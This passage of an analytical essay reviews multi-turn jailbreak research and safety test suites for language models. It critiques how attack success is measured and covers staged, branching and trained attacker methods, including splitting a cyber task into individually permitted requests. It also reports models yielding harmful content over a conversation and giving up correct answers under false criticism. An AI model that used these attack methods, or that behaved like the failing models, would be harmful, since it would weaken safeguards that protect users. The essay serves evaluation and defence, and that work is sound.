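Suppose a tester makes 500 easy requests and 500 hard ones, and that an early refusal has no effect on later replies. The model first refuses 10% of the easy requests and 80% of the hard ones. Later in the conversation, 70% of the easy requests and 5% of the hard ones succeed, whether or not the model refused them at first.

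| First reply | Easy requests | Hard requests | Later successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 50 | 400 | 35 + 20 = 55 | 12% |
| No refusal | 450 | 100 | 315 + 5 = 320 | 58% |

The early refusal had no effect on the success rate. The rate is almost five times as high in conversations without one because those conversations contained fewer hard requests.

Singhania and colleagues' results suggest such a difference. When people wrote the opening requests, the targets refused 11.6% at first, and 60.8% of the attacks eventually succeeded. With requests from the public benchmark Multi-Jail, the targets refused 49.2% at first, and 45.4% of the attacks succeeded. Singhania and colleagues note that the benchmark requests are direct questions and that developers may have trained their models on them, which could explain both the refusals and the later failures. The targets also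 refused about 27% of each of two sets of machine-written openings at first, but the attacks succeeded 50.8% of the time with one set and 61.9% with the other. Something about the requests besides the first refusal must therefore have affected the outcome.

Jordan's design avoids this problem because the same final request appears in every condition, so no condition gets more of the hard requests. An early refusal seems to reduce compliance on many models, since their compliance dropped after an unrelated refusal. Jordan also cites a 2023 experiment in which adding invented refusals to the context lowered attack success. But it is unknown how much of the drop to 6.6% comes from the refusal itself, and the results for Opus 5 show that an early refusal can also increase compliance.

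*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, used requests that sound harmful but have a harmless purpose. It tested 14 models on conversations of 4 to 12 turns in which a simulated user followed up on an unhelpful first reply. When the user explained the purpose, the models eventually gave 37.0% to 75.2% of the harmless information the user needed, up from 10.5% to 37.6% in the first reply. Without an explanation, the gains were only 4.6 to 19.9 percentage points. When the user simply objected to the refusal, the next reply was less useful than the model's average.

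They also grouped conversations by the first reply, as Singhania and colleagues did, but found no lasting safety benefit from a refusal. When users explained themselves, average harmfulness ended between 3.0 and 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, whether or not the first reply had been helpful. This grouping is also observational, and it counts any reply containing none of the needed information as a refusal, even if the assistant didn't decline the request. A separate analysis found that more harmful first replies did predict more harmful conversations. Still, the study shows that an initial refusal need not determine the rest of the conversation, at least when the user has a good reason and states it.

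With the explanations, the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply rose on every model, by 4.3 points on Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 55.6 points on Qwen3-Next-80B. Some of this rise probably comes from the larger number of replies.

Refusals might also carry over to later turns for users who never ask for anything suspicious. In *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 70% of harmless prompts early in a conversation but 56% in later turns. The study attributes the decline to replies that drifted from those expected in the scenario, and it didn't test whether earlier refusals caused it.

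The replay method that Li and colleagues used on harmless tasks could measure the effect of a refusal in an automated attack like the one from Singhania and colleagues. The tester would replace the first reply with either a refusal or a harmless partial answer and keep the requests the same in both versions.

The replay would still exclude any effect that a refusal has through the user's later messages, as Li and colleagues point out. In Singhania and colleagues' attacks, another model wrote each message after reading the previous reply, and a refusal may have led it to write a weaker message. To include that effect, the tester would have to assign the first reply at random and then let the attacker continue freely.

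## Do safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer?

An attack success rate that counts an unsafe reply at any turn, like the one from Singhania and colleagues, can't fall as conversations get longer, because a refusal at turn five doesn't undo a failure at turn two. It can rise even if the assistant's safeguards get stronger with every message. To find out whether they weaken, a tester needs to measure how often the assistant fails at turn five among the conversations in which it gave no unsafe reply in the first four turns.

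Let h(t) be this per-turn risk, the chance of failing at turn t after holding at every earlier turn. The cumulative rate F(t), the chance that the assistant has failed by turn t, follows from it:

F(t) = 1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

Each bracket is the chance that the safeguards hold at one turn, and the product of the brackets is the chance that they hold at every turn. No bracket is larger than 1, so another turn can't increase the product, and F(t) never falls.

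Suppose two assistants must not reveal the ending of the detective novel. Assistant A reveals it at the first turn in 20% of conversations, and its per-turn risk then halves each turn. Assistant B's per-turn risk starts at 1.25% and doubles each turn.

| Turn | A: per-turn risk (%) | A: cumulative (%) | B: per-turn risk (%) | B: cumulative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20.0 | 1.25 | 1.3 |
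| 2 | 10 | 28.0 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 5 | 31.6 | 5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 33.3 | 10 | 17.7 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 34.1 | 20 | 34.1 |

Both assistants have revealed the ending in 34.1% of conversations by turn five, and "success rose with every turn" is true of both, but only B's safeguards weaken as the conversation gets longer. Ending every conversation after two turns would prevent most of B's failures but few of A's.

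But a falling per-turn risk doesn't prove that safeguards get stronger. Suppose half of the target requests succeed 80% of the time at every turn and the other half 10% of the time. The per-turn risk across all the requests is then 45% at turn one, 23% at turn two, 13% at turn three and 11% at turn four. It falls because the easy requests succeed early and drop out, which leaves mostly hard ones. This effect can only lower the per-turn risk, so a rising risk would mean that either the assistant had become weaker or the attacker had become better.

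### The financial-services study

In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested nine open models with up to 72 billion parameters on 989 prompts about financial misconduct. When a model resisted, an attacker model used feedback from three judge models to write another message, for up to five rounds. The attack success rate rose from round two to round five on every model, for example from 94.7% to 98.3% on domyn-small-9B. Dimino and colleagues conclude that resistance in the early rounds often doesn't last.

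The success rates are cumulative, although the paper doesn't label them that way. Each rate is a share of all the prompts, each run stops at the first harmful disclosure, and only prompts that haven't yet succeeded go on to the next round. We can therefore calculate the per-turn risk from the published figures. On domyn-small-9B, 87.9% of the prompts had succeeded after round one and 94.7% after round two, so the risk in round two was (94.7 − 87.9) / (100 − 87.9), or 56%. The table gives the results for four of the models.

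| Model | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) | Round 4 (%) | Round 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| domyn-small-9B | 88 | 56 | 43 | 27 | 23 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 79 | 47 | 58 | 48 | 54 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 53 | 49 | 54 | 44 | 34 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59 | 14 | 21 | 16 | 15 |

None of the nine models became steadily weaker. The risk of a successful attack was highest in round one for eight of them, and about the same in rounds one and three for Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B. Dimino and colleagues single out that model because the cumulative attack success rate rose from 76.3% by round two to 95.9% by round five. But an attacker with about a 50% chance of success in each round will almost always succeed within five rounds, even if the model gets no weaker.

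The study shows that someone who keeps trying will almost always succeed against most of these models, but it can't show whether their safeguards became stronger or weaker. The easy prompts dropped out first, which lowers the per-turn risk, but the judges' feedback may have improved the attacker's messages, which would raise it. The later figures also rest on few prompts, with only about 22 left for the fifth round on domyn-small-9B.

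Dimino and colleagues also report that the disclosures became more severe as the rounds went on. Their evidence is a score that takes severity into account but averages over all prompts, including those the model handled safely. This average gets worse whenever more prompts succeed, even if each disclosure is no more severe than before. Between rounds two and five, the number of successes on domyn-small-9B rose by 3.8% and the score worsened by 3.1%. On Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, successes rose by 26% and the score worsened by 19%. Both results are roughly what we would expect if severity had stayed the same. Reporting the average severity of the new disclosures in each round would show whether severity increased.

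The models may not have had access to the earlier turns. The paper describes a growing dialogue, but its formula for the model's reply takes only the latest message as input. If the formula is correct, each round was a separate single-turn attempt, and the results don't show whether safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer. The models also had a system prompt that assigned them a role explaining financial crimes without moral judgment, which may be why so many prompts succeeded in the first round.

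### ADVERSA

A smaller study tested stronger models. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) ran automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each model faced five harmful goals, with one conversation of up to ten rounds per goal, for 15 conversations in total. Three judge models scored every reply from 1 (flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and an attack counted as successful if at least two judges gave a 4 or 5.

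Four of the 15 attacks succeeded, all in the first two rounds. Three of the 15 (20%) succeeded in round one, and one of the remaining 12 (8%) succeeded in round two. In the other 11 conversations, the scores varied at first and then settled at 1 or 2 by rounds six to ten. Owiredu-Ashley concludes that sustained pressure did not gradually weaken the models' safeguards.

The three attacks that succeeded in the first round needed no prior conversation. Only the attack on GPT-5.2 depended on an earlier turn. The model refused the first message, and the attacker then presented the same request as having a legitimate purpose.

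Owiredu-Ashley reports an overall success rate of 26.7% from only fifteen conversations and gives no margin of error. The Wilson interval, which is standard for small samples, runs from about 11% to 52%. The comparison between models is weaker still, because each model was tested in only five conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in two of its five (an interval of 12% to 77%), and the other two models failed in one each (4% to 62%).

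The absence of late failures is also less conclusive than it looks. If 24% of the conversations that survive two rounds went on to fail by round ten, a steady risk of a little over 3% per round, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 11 of them (0.76¹¹). The study therefore makes a large late increase in risk unlikely for these goals and this attacker, but it can't rule out a small one.

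In preliminary experiments, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write an attack, so Owiredu-Ashley trained another model to write them. That model still refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini received no message in those rounds, but they still counted towards the ten-round limit, which made Gemini look more resistant than it was. The distortion was probably small, because Gemini's five conversations lasted 41 rounds in total and the refusals affected only about 7% of them. Owiredu-Ashley instead writes that Gemini missed three of ten possible attacks.

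The attacker's tendency to drift off task may have mattered more. In earlier runs of up to 30 turns, the attacker stopped pursuing its goal after about 15 turns and began thanking the target for its insights. Owiredu-Ashley then limited conversations to ten rounds and instructed the attacker to stay on task. A milder form of the same drift could still explain some of the late refusals, since a model can easily keep refusing when the attacker is no longer pursuing its goal. Refusals already in the transcript could also have contributed, given how much an earlier refusal lowered compliance on many models in Jordan's experiments.

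A tester could separate these explanations by sending the attacker's message from round eight alone in a new conversation. If the model refused it just as often there, the message, rather than the history, would explain the refusals. If the model granted it more often in the new conversation, the history would have strengthened the safeguards.

Extra turns also had diminishing returns on older models. In *Exploring Straightforward Methods for Automatic Conversational Red-Teaming*, Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues (2025) used Mixtral 8x7B, a 2023 model, as both attacker and target. They averaged the harmfulness of the replies at each turn and found that the benefit of further turns tended to shrink after the third or fourth. Unlike a cumulative rate, this average could have fallen, so the early increase wasn't just a result of how they counted.

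### Long conversations without an attacker

Most long conversations don't involve an attacker. Someone may talk to an assistant for hours about a divorce or an illness. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a crisis hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, after many messages over a long period, give an answer that violates its safeguards.

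OpenAI's claim is about per-turn risk, because it compares an early reply with a late one. The claim is more credible because it is an admission against the company's interest. But OpenAI published no failure rates by conversation length and didn't say how long a conversation must be before the problem appears.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update had led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour. According to The Decoder, the company also said the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer and more difficult conversations.

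In May 2026, OpenAI announced further improvements in long conversations where the risk becomes clear only over time. Safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI didn't publish the rates behind these percentages, so it's hard to tell how safe the model became. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60%, which leaves 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10% unsafe.

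OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, contain actual scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated user holds an extended conversation about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm and responds to what the model writes. OpenAI introduced it partly because models were already scoring close to the maximum on some earlier tests. The simulated users are "realistic, yet adversarial", so the conversations are harder than ordinary ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the share of replies that complied with the company's policies:

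| Model | Mental health (%) | Emotional reliance (%) | Self-harm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 75.3 | 85.7 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.5 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0 | 91.5 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1 | 95.3 | 85.6 |

Newer models were not consistently safer. On self-harm, the share of replies that violated policy rose from 2.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 14.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The smaller GPT-5.6 models had lower rates than Sol, at 5.3% for Terra and 9.5% for Luna.

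These scores still don't show whether safeguards weaken with length, because they average over all the replies in a conversation. Sol could have scored 85.6% by being equally reliable throughout, or by complying with policy in 95.6% of replies in the first half of each conversation and 75.6% in the second. OpenAI could answer the question by publishing the results for each turn.

The scores also don't measure the share of conversations that contain a violation. In conversations with ten replies each, Sol's score of 85.6% would mean at least one violation in 79% of conversations if violations were independent (1 − 0.856¹⁰). If they all fell in the same few conversations, the share could be as low as about 14%. The share of conversations without a violation could therefore be far below 85.6%.

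Simulated conversations may also exaggerate the problem. In August, OpenAI tested an updated version of Sol for ChatGPT and found a statistically significant decline on the self-harm conversations compared with the model it replaced. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that online experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses, a discrepancy the company planned to investigate. Real users may rarely behave like the simulated ones, or the failures may be too rare for the online experiments to detect. In July, OpenAI had forecast that about 0.02% of Sol's replies in ordinary ChatGPT use would violate its mental-health policy. Even a doubling of that rate would be hard to detect without a very large sample.

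In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in high-severity situations where the risk comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. This claim concerns how well the model uses context, which may differ from how well its safeguards hold up over a hundred messages.

A tester could measure the effect of length directly by varying the number of turns in the unrelated-turns control proposed above for the accumulation hypothesis. With the detective-novel assistant, the tester could ask "Who sank the ferry?" at turn 3, 30 or 100, after friendly discussion of other books, and score only the reply to that question. A higher failure rate at turn 100 then couldn't come from the assistant having more chances to fail.

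### What changes inside the model

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, stay the same throughout a conversation. But its internal activity changes as the transcript gets longer, and researchers can measure this change in open models.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers average the points for harmful prompts and the points for harmless ones, and call the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one a refusal direction. The further a new point lies along this direction, the more the model's activity resembles its activity on prompts it would normally refuse.

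Li and colleagues also measured this signal in their study of shuffled role-play scenes, though only in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the last layer, it was 2.35 when the original harmful request was made alone. During a role-play attack, it was 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third. They describe this as a steady drift away from refusal.

The signal fell at every step, but 94% of the total drop came at the first turn. That turn also reworded the request and introduced a role, so the drop more likely reflects the new wording than the length of the conversation. Only the remaining decline, from 0.13 to slightly below zero, came as the conversation got longer.

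Other measurements in the study also suggest an abrupt change. On a two-dimensional map of the model's activity, the conversation jumped from the region associated with refusal to the one associated with compliance, then moved in small steps. The map was made with t-SNE, which shows which points are close together more reliably than how far apart they are, so the size of the jump is not very meaningful. Li and colleagues also found sharp peaks in the statistical link between the prompt and the model's activity at the names that introduced the role. They conclude that safeguards can fail without eroding gradually, which fits *ADVERSA*'s early successes better than gradual erosion does.

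In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) looked for a different signal, one that separates harmful conversations from harmless ones whether or not the model refuses. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B under three automated attacks. They measured separation as the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation has a stronger signal than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 50%.

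The two kinds of conversation generally became easier to tell apart at later turns. They were easiest to tell apart when the model had the full conversation, and usually harder when the researchers removed the history or merged all the turns into one message. If the attacks worked by disguising the harmful aim, one would expect the difference to shrink at later turns. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that the attacks don't succeed by suppressing the model's internal representation of harm.

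They also raise a simpler explanation for the clearer signal: later messages state the harmful aim more openly. In the detective-novel example, "Who sank the ferry?" is easier to recognise as a request for the ending than a question about the island, however many turns come before it.

The two studies' findings are compatible because a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. Husieva and Alvarez found only a weak relationship between the direction for harm and a direction related to refusal. However, they derived the refusal-related direction by comparing successful attacks with failed ones, so it may also reflect other differences between those conversations.

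Neither study shows that the internal changes cause the failures. A weaker refusal signal might make the model comply, but milder wording could also lower the signal and separately raise compliance. Li and colleagues point out that harmless technical discussions and creative writing also produce little refusal activity, so a low signal doesn't by itself mean that safeguards have failed. Their experiments with shuffled and shortened histories changed the text and not the internal activity, so the results can't show which internal change was responsible. Husieva and Alvarez describe their analysis as correlational.

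A weaker refusal signal may help cause these failures. Earlier work on single prompts, which both papers cite, found that suppressing a refusal direction stopped models from refusing a wide range of harmful requests. To test whether the same signal explains failures in conversations, researchers could take the transcript of a successful attack, restore the signal to its level when the request is made directly, and have the model answer again with the transcript unchanged. They would need to compare the result with that of an equally large change in a random direction, because any large change might disrupt the answer. If only restoring the signal brought back the refusal, that would be good evidence that its loss had contributed to the failure. The experiment would also need to include newer and larger models, since all four models in these studies date from 2024 and have no more than 9 billion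 parameters.

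## How do test suites choose which conversations to run?

If each user message in a five-turn conversation makes one of seven kinds of move, such as setting up a role, asking something slightly bolder or rewording a refused request, there are 7⁵ = 16,807 possible sequences, even before wording is considered. Allowing any length from two to six turns raises the total to 137,249. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,389 conversations and 2,665 distinct harmful goals. Running every five-turn sequence once for each of those goals would take about 45 million conversations.

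Every suite therefore runs a sample, and how it picks the sample affects what its success rate means. A random sample shows how common failures are, but it can miss rare ones. If one sequence in a thousand works, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of missing them all. A tester who searches for failures is more likely to find one, but the resulting rate depends on the quality of the search as well as the weakness of the model.

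Test designers choose conversations in six main ways, which they can also combine.

| Way of choosing | What it covers | What it misses | Main cost | What stays the same between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay conversations by human testers | Tactics that people thought of and tried | Tactics that work only on newer models | Human time, paid once | The user's messages, and sometimes the replies |
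| Write scripts in advance | Many topics and lengths | Follow-ups to what the assistant actually says | Writing and filtering; each run is cheap | The user's messages |
| Follow a staged plan | One chosen progression, in depth | Attacks that don't fit the stages | Extra model calls to read replies and write messages | The stages and rules, but not the wording |
| Adapt to each reply | Openings that a particular reply creates | Paths the tester didn't take | An extra model call at every turn | The tester's instructions |
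| Explore several branches | Alternatives from the same point | Paths the tester gives up on too early | Calls that multiply with the branches | The budget and the search rules |
| Learn from outcomes | Weaknesses specific to the target | Whatever the tester stopped trying | Often thousands of calls in training | The trained tester, if someone saves it |

### Stored conversations and the replay problem

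Human testers find tactics that a suite's designer may not have considered. MHJ, a 2024 collection, contains 537 conversations by human testers, each 2 to 34 turns long. According to Shen, Toyoda and Leung's *AMT-X* (2026), the testers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated single-turn attacks beat less than 10% of the time.

Human testers also aren't limited to a single conversation, as most suites are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how the firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests testing Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. In ten sessions, the testers split a task into requests that Anthropic's policy allowed individually. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, each with help from a second, less capable model, so a stored transcript of one conversation with one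 assistant couldn't represent the attack.

Replaying a whole transcript again raises the problem of frozen replies, this time written by another model. The model under test may therefore be completing a conversation it would never have reached. Suppose an older assistant described the doctor's movements at turn three of a conversation about the detective novel, and the new assistant would decline to do so nine times out of ten. The new assistant names the culprit in 40% of conversations that contain the description and in 5% of those in which it declined. The replay test would give a success rate of 40%, but a real user asking the same questions would succeed only 8.5% of the time (0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5%). The test can also underestimate the success rate, if the new assistant would have revealed more at turn three than the old one did.

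Regenerating the replies from the stored user messages avoids this, but the messages may not fit the new replies. For example, a user message such as "You said the doctor went up on deck. What did he do there?" makes little sense after a refusal.

Scripts written without a particular assistant in mind have the same weakness. Song and colleagues had a model rate how naturally their scripted conversations flowed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.95 with GPT-4.1-mini but 0.71 with Llama-3.1-8B. They observed that Llama-3.1-8B tends to give short refusals that cut the dialogue off, which may explain part of the difference. A method that writes its attacks during the conversation scored 0.88 and 0.76, respectively.

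A suite could report how often the assistant answers every intermediate request in a scripted conversation, and give the attack success rate separately for those conversations. If only 10% of conversations met that condition, a low overall success rate would be weak evidence of how the assistant handles a completed escalation.

### How *MultiBreak* chooses its scripts

For each harmful goal, Song and colleagues draw three lengths at random from two to six turns and have a language model write one conversation of each length. They stop at six turns to limit cost. Varying the length improves on suites that use a single length, such as CoSafe, whose conversations all have three turns. Drawing lengths at random also prevents harder goals from systematically getting longer conversations.

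However, the draw balances only the conversations the model proposes. To enter the suite, most of them then had to succeed in at least 75% of the pairings between four open target models and the judges, sometimes after a rewrite. If longer conversations pass this filter more often, the final suite will contain more of them. The procedure also doesn't balance the orderings, since the model that writes a five-turn script decides what comes first.

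The filter changed the mix of topics. Advice in regulated fields such as medicine and finance grew from 8.2% of the original goals to 24.8% of the final conversations, while fraud fell from 20.2% to 8.7%. Song and colleagues attribute such shifts to differences in difficulty. An overall success rate on the suite therefore gives extra weight to topics where attacks had already worked.

This selection makes one of the paper's main results less surprising. With Llama Guard as the judge, *MultiBreak* had a success rate of 83.3% on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, compared with 29.3% for MHJ, the next best suite. Most of *MultiBreak*'s conversations had already succeeded against several models before the comparison, whereas human testers wrote MHJ's messages in response to other models' replies. The gap was also much smaller when GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, with *MultiBreak* at 26.6% and the next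 best suite at 23.5%. People who checked a sample of the DeepSeek model's replies agreed with Llama Guard 77% of the time and with a GPT judge only 13% of the time, so the higher rate is probably closer to the truth for that model. But Llama Guard also labelled 60% of the harmless replies in the sample as harmful.

Song and colleagues also ran a small experiment that gives a better idea of how well the scripts work when they haven't been selected for success. They took 50 new requests and compared asking them directly with using scripts of two to six turns and of seven to ten turns, apparently without the filter. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate was 8.0% for direct requests, 20.8% for the shorter scripts and 14.8% for the longer ones. The corresponding rates were 8.0%, 14.8% and 16.8% on Qwen3-8B, and 14.0%, 16.8% and 17.8% on the DeepSeek model. A rate of 8.0% is only four successes, so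 only the gain on Llama-3.1-8B looks substantial, and going beyond six turns brought no clear benefit.

*MultiBreak* is more useful for comparing models on a large set of difficult conversations than for estimating how often a six-turn conversation succeeds. Its filter discards conversations that fail on current models, so it also misses any that would work only on future ones.

### A staged plan

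A staged plan sets how a conversation progresses but leaves the wording open. The simulated users in Guo and colleagues' harm-amplification study followed a simple plan of this kind, working through the steps of a project. Shen and colleagues give each stage an objective, a turn limit and a rule for moving on that depends on how the assistant has responded.

These suites are designed to be repeatable. Two laboratories that use the same stages and rules can compare how far each conversation got and at which stage it succeeded. The transcripts will still differ, because the assistant's replies vary from run to run and how the rules apply depends on those replies.

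Shen and colleagues tested six frontier models on one goal from each of seven categories, making 42 model-goal pairs. The full plan obtained at least some usable content in 97.6% to 100% of the pairs, and complete, usable content in 66.7% to 78.6%. When they stopped the plan at an early stage, it obtained at least some usable content in only 29% to 36% of the pairs (about 12 to 15 of 42). Allowing the later stages raised this to 97.6% (41 of 42).

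Shen and colleagues conclude that success depends strongly on how many stages the tester may use. The difference is far too large to be chance, but part of it follows from the design. The stages meant to obtain the content come late in the plan, so stopping early removes the request for the answer as well as some of the preparation. Replacing the early stages with harmless turns would show whether they contribute anything.

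The rates also reflect an unusually well-informed attacker. During the conversation, the tester received scores and feedback from the automatic judge, which Shen and colleagues point out a real attacker wouldn't ordinarily have. The 42 pairings also cover only seven goals, so they provide little evidence of how the plan would do on other requests.

### Adapting and branching

Adaptive testing makes models harder to compare. The conversations soon diverge, as they did in Cisco's test of Grok, so a gap between two models' success rates may partly reflect how well the tester happened to do against each one. It helps to use the same tester, instructions and budget for both models, and repeated runs show how much of the gap could be due to chance.

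A branching tester can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Anthropic uses one called rewind-attacker, in which a language model plays a human red-teamer seeking help with cyberattacks. It can call the assistant up to 400 times and learns when the safeguards have blocked a request. An automatic check confirms whether it achieved its goal. Over eight runs per model, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as its predecessor, Fable 5.

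Rewinding lets a tester try the target request many more times with the same number of calls. With 400 calls, a tester who starts afresh each time can hold 80 five-turn conversations, while one who keeps the first four turns and retries only the last gets 396 attempts at the target request. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 55% in the first case and 98% in the second. In both cases, the successful transcript would look like an ordinary five-turn conversation, with no trace of the failed attempts. Reports of branching tests therefore need to include the number of calls used before the first success, as well as whether the test succeeded.

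Branching can also waste test runs. If the first four turns have already made the assistant more likely to refuse, trying hundreds of new endings may achieve less than changing the opening once.

### Fixed tests compared with testers that learn

*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares fixed tests with testers that learn from their successes and failures, using three tasks. In the first, the tester falsely criticised a correct answer to try to make the assistant withdraw it. In the second, it tried to make the assistant ignore a preference the user had mentioned earlier, such as a dietary restriction. In the third, it tried to obtain harmful text listed in AdvBench.

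The fixed tests came from existing benchmarks. For the learned tests, Huang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by rewarding it when its messages succeeded. One version wrote a single message and the other wrote two, with the assistant replying in between. As a control, they prompted a small model to write test messages without this training. The table gives average success rates across five target models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

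| Task | Fixed tests (%) | Prompted only (%) | Learned, one message (%) | Learned, two messages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a correct answer | 4.4 | 1.9 | 41.8 | 38.7 |
| Ignoring a preference | 25.0 | 7.7 | 14.6 | 19.3 |
| Producing harmful text | – | 3.8 | 76.8 | 35.0 |

The first task gives the clearest case against relying on fixed tests. Four of the five models failed in at most 1.4% of cases on the fixed tests, which dated from February 2024. The better of the learned testers succeeded against the same four models 21% to 52% of the time. A score near zero on an old suite therefore doesn't show that the failure has gone away. Huang and colleagues think the pattern of failure has shifted in newer models, though developers may also have trained on the public tests.

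The learned testers had an advantage because they practised on the same 73 opening questions that Huang and colleagues used to measure success. That is acceptable for finding failures, but success rates may be lower on new questions. Some of what the testers learned carries over to other questions. In a further experiment on one model, training on a single opening question still gave an average success rate of about 30%.

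On the second task, however, the fixed tests found more failures than either learned tester on three of the five models. There were only 20 test cases, so the fixed tests' 40% rate on two of those models has a margin of error of about 21 points, and the ranking could easily change with more cases. Still, the claim in the paper's summary that fixed tests find few or no failures doesn't fit this task. The third task had no fixed benchmark, so the study shows only that a trained tester did far better than an untrained one.

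In the third task, the tester that wrote one message succeeded more than twice as often as the one that wrote two. Huang and colleagues suggest that more turns make it harder for the tester to learn which message led to success, and that the tester may favour direct approaches over ones that begin indirectly. The second turn therefore probably didn't make the assistants safer. When an automated search over long conversations finds little, the search may have been too weak, so the result can't rule out that effective sequences exist.

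Training the learned tester took a few thousand calls to the target model. An alternative that learned from 140,000 existing chatbot conversations needed 10 to 100 times as much data from each target and was less successful on all three tasks. However, that data can be reused for many test goals, whereas the first kind of tester must be retrained for each one.

### When a tester keeps finding the same failure

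Huang and colleagues found that their learned testers tended to settle on a single pattern. In the task about correct answers, one tester came to rely on abruptly telling the assistant that its last statement was wrong, which worked 51.6% of the time.

The success rate alone doesn't show how many different weaknesses a tester has found. A tester that finds one weakness and exploits it 500 times can score as well as one that finds 50 different weaknesses. If the developer then trains the model to resist that one pattern, the first tester's success rate will fall sharply, but the other 49 weaknesses will remain. Huang and colleagues got more variety by training several testers on different examples, though some of the patterns those testers found rarely worked.

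Rewarding variety during training can help a tester find more strategies that work. A tester trained this way in *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest earlier testers on three frontier models. The most successful strategies differed between GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, so a tester that used only the best strategy for one model could make the other look safer than it is.

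The tester's attacks were successful as well as varied. Although it had been trained only against Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded within ten attempts for 71.0% of the AdvBench goals on Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 11.0% for TROJail, the most varied of the earlier testers. Such testers can also be fast once trained. Those running locally took 0.03 to 0.21 seconds to generate an attack, not counting training, while earlier testers that repeatedly called a large model took 2.6 to 3.6 seconds.

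A trained attacker may do much worse against a newer model with its safeguards on. The security firm Gray Swan ran its own trained attacker on Fable 5.1 with 200 harmful or dual-use queries and, according to Anthropic, obtained useful information for only two. The queries, the model and the safeguards all differ from those in *CoFiBreak*, so the two results don't show which of these caused the difference.

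Variety is hard to measure because a conversation's topic largely determines how similar it looks to others. *CoFiBreak* compared attacks by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Identical meanings have a similarity of 1. In one comparison, attacks with the same goal but different strategies had an average similarity of 0.65, while those with the same strategy but different goals averaged 0.35. A suite that applied one strategy to a thousand topics could therefore appear very diverse.

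The diversity score in *MultiBreak* has this limitation. If pᵢ is the share of conversations on topic i, and there are K = 26 topics, the score is

D = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₆ log p₂₆) / log K.

One measure of a test suite's topic diversity is 0 when all the conversations concern one topic and 1 when they are spread evenly across the 26 topics. *MultiBreak* scores 0.942, and four earlier suites score between 0.680 and 0.843. But a suite that used the same order of turns in every conversation would still score 1 if it covered the topics equally.

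Suites could also measure their coverage of orderings. Seven kinds of move form 49 ordered pairs, counting a move followed by itself. A five-turn conversation contains four consecutive pairs, so 13 well-chosen conversations can cover all 49. Measuring pairs wouldn't cover patterns of three or more turns, but it would show whether a suite included, for example, a role play directly after a reworded request.

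### What Anthropic discloses about its own tests

Anthropic uses adaptive simulated users for its general multi-turn safety tests. Its policy experts specify the user's persona, objectives and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 writes the user's messages. A new suite on influence operations, such as networks of fictitious citizens posting online, contains 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. The simulated users reveal their deceptive intent gradually, and even partial help towards a harmful outcome counts as a failure. The 160 conversations provide less information than 160 independent tests would, because ten share each scenario.

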